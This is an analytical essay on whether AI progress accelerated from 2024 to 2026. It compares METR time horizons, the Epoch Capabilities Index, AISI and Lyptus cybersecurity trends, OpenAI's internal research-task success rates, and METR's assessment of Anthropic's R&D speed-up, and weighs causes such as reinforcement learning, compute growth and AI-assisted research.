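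Cotra thinks an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks probably won't be able to do projects of every size by having some copies manage and others carry out the parts. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and can keep at tedious work, so they can do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would bother with.

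One of her colleagues at METR therefore proposed another measure of difficulty, the calendar time a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this is nearly the same as the time one person needs, but for longer tasks the two should diverge.

This would affect the measured growth rate. If team time above 40 hours grew only as the square root of solo time, a task with four times as much work would take a team twice as long. An AI whose time horizon in team time doubled every seven months would then double its solo-time horizon every three and a half months. METR's chart would show growth speeding up even if AI were improving no faster at what makes long tasks hard. The speed-up of 2024 and 2025 can't have come from this, because nearly all of it happened below 20 hours, but this could explain a speed-up in the chart from 2026 on.

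### Judgement and real research work

METR's judgement tasks gave weaker results. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's staff then scored. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Faisal writes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. The two reports don't fully agree, although an evaluation can come close to being useful and still not be good enough to use.

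In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him and that he welcomed the more creative tests.

There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend. Models progressed from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, but we can't compare that with a doubling every 3.6 months without a scale in minutes. METR's Matt Putz said that tasks like these are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

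OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks that the company's staff give them. These tasks lie somewhere between METR's tasks and pure judgement. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Drawing METR's curve through the middle of these two ranges gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The time horizon therefore doubled every five months, starting from a far lower level than on METR's tasks. If the curve had the same slope in both months, the doubling time would be about three and a half months, close to METR's figure.

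With separate slopes, the 80% time horizon, by contrast, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same seven months, because October's curve is flatter. Both values are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data. Naam's argument depends on this part of the curve. He puts the 80% time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, and he finds the gap has been growing.

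Some of that gap existed from the start, because METR's task lengths are based on how long people new to the code take. If the gap is also growing, METR's tasks overstate the pace of improvement on real research. OpenAI's data are consistent with a growing gap at an 80% success rate but give much less support for one at 50%.

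## 2024 to 2026: whether other measures of AI progress also sped up, and why

Epoch AI's index of general capability and two sets of cybersecurity tests also show faster progress, with recent growth rates about 70% to 90% above their earlier ones. These measures use different tasks from METR's, so their speed-up is evidence that errors in METR's task lengths didn't cause the faster growth since 2024. But they share some weaknesses with METR's measure, and one of the measures that Epoch AI examined shows no speed-up.

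### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for each AI model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index doesn't use human working times, so errors in those times can't distort it.

To look for a change in growth, Epoch AI took the 17 models, out of 149, that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break and tried 5,000 dates for the break. The date that gave the smallest errors was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

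Resampling the models gives a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio, and of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Two lines have a lower (better) BIC than one, 47.0 against 50.4, and had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resampled datasets. This is decent evidence for a break, though BIC doesn't fully account for the search for the break date. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve.

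The ECI rises roughly in a straight line when time horizons grow exponentially, so we can compare the two. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8.3 points a year means a doubling time of 219 days, close to METR's long-run trend, and 15.5 points a year means 118 days, close to its recent trend. The rule comes from models that METR had measured, so this agreement is partly built in, but the 1.85-fold speedup doesn't depend on the rule.

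However, the ECI has the same slow year as METR's chart. These are the gains between some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data:

| Period | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 21.8 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 26.7 | 17 |

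Growth after April 2024 returned to its pace before the slow year if that earlier pace is measured from Gopher, a DeepMind model, but was more than twice as fast if it is measured from GPT-3.5, released three months later. The scores of these old models are too uncertain to tell which comparison is right. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI warns against relying on point estimates from before 2023.

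Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change much if the pre-2023 models are excluded. But the earlier line then covers almost entirely the slow year. The ECI is therefore good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence that it became faster than it was before GPT-4. METR's series is more useful for comparing recent progress with progress before GPT-4, because it goes back to GPT-2.

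Later data show no further change in the growth of the top score. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That is slightly below 15.5 but within the range of 13 to 18 that Epoch AI gave for growth after the break.

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of trends covered two measures besides the ECI and METR's time horizons. An index built from several maths benchmarks also sped up. WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine learning code in five attempts without outside tools, showed no clear speed-up, and a single straight line fit its results best. As a possible explanation, Epoch AI suggests that AI companies haven't focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. However, it has only about a year of WeirdML results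 from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and maths. AI companies have worked hard on both, and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the speed-up may be less general than its headline numbers suggest. The ECI and METR's chart can't share errors in task lengths, but both could overstate progress if companies increasingly train models on the kinds of problems that appear in tests.

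### Cybersecurity and other subjects

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates time horizons from its own cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. In November 2025, it estimated that both the 50% and the 80% time horizon were doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time for the 80% time horizon had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026.

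Growth didn't necessarily speed up by 70% over that winter. The 4.7-month estimate covers models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but AISI gives no starting date for the earlier estimate. If the earlier estimate included older models, part of the difference comes from the choice of period. The newer estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

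AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. Newer models gain the most from a higher limit, so the current one probably makes recent growth look slower.

Two models that AISI tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI says it's unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos passed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 passed five every time. Such results can show that a model is above the old trend, but not how far above.

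AISI used its own tasks, so its trend is more independent of METR's suite than a reanalysis of METR's data would be. But its method is nearly the same as METR's and has nearly the same weaknesses. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had only a few timed attempts on the six longest tasks. If experts generally overestimate how long hard tasks take, both AISI's trend and METR's are too steep. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon since late 2024, but this isn't separate confirmation because it uses METR's data.

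Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professional security experts. It found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The best models at the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a time horizon of about three hours. That is about a quarter of the 12 hours METR gives for Opus 4.6, but growth has recently been faster on both sets of tasks.

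| Measure | Earlier or long-run growth | Recent growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | doubling every 8 months | doubling every 4.7 months | 1.7 |
| Lyptus Research, cybersecurity | doubling every 9.8 months | doubling every 5.7 months | 1.7 |
| METR, TH1 | doubling every 196 days | doubling every 109 days | 1.8 |
| METR, TH1.1 | doubling every 196 days | doubling every 89 days | 2.2 |

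The Lyptus and METR ratios compare recent growth with growth over a longer period that includes it, so growth before 2024 was slower than the middle column shows. The ratio on METR's old suite is in line with the others, while the one on TH1.1 is higher. This is consistent with a real speed-up that the change of tasks in January 2026 exaggerated, but the uncertainties are too large to be sure.

In July 2025, METR also used nine existing benchmarks to compare time horizons across subjects. In maths, science questions and programming, time horizons were doubling every two to six months. Those for operating a computer through its screen were much shorter but grew about as fast, while self-driving improved more slowly. The comparison shows that fast growth wasn't limited to METR's own tasks, although METR had to estimate many of the task lengths. Most of the benchmarks cover only a few years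 of models, so they can't show when the fast growth began.

Revenue is a measure of AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the total can grow faster even if no company's growth rate rises. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it is weak evidence of when the models began to improve faster.

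### Faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025

The speed-ups described so far all date from 2024. On 5 November 2026, METR reported a later one at one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that earlier period comes after the ECI's break, so METR is asking whether growth sped up again.

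Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. Anthropic's models' scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the last year's gains equal those of the two years before.

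The result rests partly on models that nobody outside the company can use. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate is higher because it adds the newest unreleased models.

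Other choices give lower numbers:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | 1.7 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| One-off jump for Claude Mythos | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds that the underlying trend is only 1.4 times as steep as before.

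METR offers two possible explanations for why the estimate is lower when all developers' models are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Another possibility is that Anthropic was just catching up with its competitors.

We can check this with Epoch AI's public scores. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's score rose by 12.5 points a year. Sonnet 4.5 was then 3.6 points behind GPT-5, the top-scoring model. If Anthropic closed that gap in one year while the top score rose by 14 points, its own score would rise by 17.6 points, or 1.4 times its earlier rate. Growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate would take a rise of about 24 points, so catching up could explain a bit less than half of the extra growth. This comparison is rough because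 the AECI uses different benchmarks.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli also checked the catching-up explanation with public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

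Outsiders can't test most of this judgement because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In reply to Ord, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair reply to someone who trusts METR, but everyone else can judge only the test scores, which are the weaker evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the size of the effect was hard to determine.

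If the pace of progress across the whole frontier had doubled on top of the 2024 speed-up, this should be visible in public models by now. The ECI's growth would have risen from 15.5 to about 29 points a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it has been 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's internal index, which uses other benchmarks, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The newsletter thezvi calls METR's result unsurprising but acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. So far, the second speed-up has been found at only one company, and the finding depends heavily on unreleased models.

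### OpenAI's research tasks and real work

All the measures above except revenue rely on tests. OpenAI's figures for agents on its own research tasks come closer to measuring real work. The agents' estimated success rates at least doubled from March to October 2026, to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work, according to OpenAI's estimates for August to October, reported by TechRadar. Agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing software for running finished models.

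The average success rate can therefore change without any change in the agents. If communication rose from 10% to 30% of tasks and the rest were infrastructure, the average would rise from 46% to 51% with the same model. The average can also fall, because researchers may give harder tasks to agents they have learned to trust. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, so some of the improvement may come from using more computing power per task.

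Naam thinks such data show that benchmark trends are badly misleading. The evidence is much stronger for his claim about the level of AI performance than for his claim about its growth.

Naam finds that 80% time horizons at OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than those projected from ECI scores. OpenAI's is about 16 minutes. Part of this gap was expected, because METR's contractors take up to ten times as long as experts who know the project. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of three to four, which is about two doublings, or seven months of progress at a doubling time of 110 days. A constant gap like this does not affect the growth rate.

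Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening. If so, benchmarks overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. But four months is a very short period, and OpenAI's shortest published category here is two to four hours, so Naam has to extrapolate far below it to measure a slowdown at 16 minutes. The figures for the 50% time horizon, which need less extrapolation, are closer to METR's trend.

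Even if Naam is right about growth in 2026, AI progress on real work might still have sped up in 2024. Suppose that time horizons on real research doubled every 14 months before 2024 and every seven months since. Their growth rate would have doubled, but they would still be growing more slowly than METR's time horizons and falling further behind every month. Testing this would require success rates from 2023 on the same kind of research tasks.

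### Which causes fit the dates

The proposed causes predict faster growth at different times:

| Cause | When growth should speed up | What should happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | During 2024, as companies began to scale it up | A slowdown once it uses a large share of training compute |
| Faster growth in computing power | When spending on training begins to grow faster | Fast growth for as long as spending keeps up the pace |
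| One unusually large training run | When that model appears, in spring 2026 for Mythos | A return to the old slope from a higher level |
| AI's help with AI research | Autumn 2025 at the earliest | Further acceleration, unless another input limits progress |

Reinforcement learning fits the 2024 speed-up best. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. That is after the ECI's April break and the end of its interval in August, but a jump in scores would explain the difference, because Epoch AI forces its two lines to meet. If scores jumped by three points in September and then rose by an extra 7.1 points a year, lines drawn through the two periods would cross five months earlier, in April. Epoch AI found such a jump when reasoning models arrived.

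Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the ECI record by four points in May 2024, and the time horizon METR measured tripled between GPT-4o in May and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. Neither Gemini 1.5 Pro nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model. Other training improvements must have contributed, possibly including earlier uses of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, companies also began using more computing power to generate answers at around the same time, so these effects can't be separated by date.

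The gain may be temporary because reinforcement learning started from such a small share of training compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by raising its total by 9%. If the share were already 50%, a tenfold increase would require 5.5 times as much total compute. Popst argues in a comment on the Alignment Forum that AI companies are scaling up expensive methods from very low baselines, which would produce a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

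The slowdown had not happened by autumn 2026. The ECI was still rising nearly as fast as in 2025, and METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time was close to the rate since 2024. Either reinforcement learning could still be scaled up, or another source of progress had begun to replace it.

Growth in computing power can explain a speed-up only if that growth itself became faster, because steady growth was already part of the slower trend before 2024. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. The two findings are compatible if the extra money went into staff, experiments or data instead of larger training runs.

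Ord's explanation is different, because a single large run can cause a jump without any lasting change in the growth of compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos. This is roughly in line with the industry's longer compute trend, but it could be above Anthropic's own trend. If so, later models should fall back towards the old slope. So far they haven't, since METR's estimate rose to 1.9, above Anthropic's earlier 1.7, when it added the newest models. The difference is well within the error, but the estimate should fall if the jump was a one-off.

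AI's help with research came too late to explain the 2024 speed-up. Popst doubts that AI sped up any researcher at an AI company before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Those models came out in autumn 2025, at least 18 months after the ECI's break. That timing matches the start of Anthropic's later speed-up almost too closely, because even a very useful research assistant should take months to affect finished models. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

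If that share applies to the extra growth, AI alone would multiply Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, far more than some informed observers expected. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering work 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also needs other kinds of work, computing power for experiments, and larger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that overall progress would be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong.

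Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, and even if the estimates were accurate, the company as a whole wouldn't work 12 times as fast. If AI makes 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes about half as long. Making that 55% infinitely fast would raise the total speed-up only from 2 times to 2.2 times. For the acceleration to continue, AI must therefore take over more of the remaining work. According to The Indian Express, METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous research would soon play a larger role.
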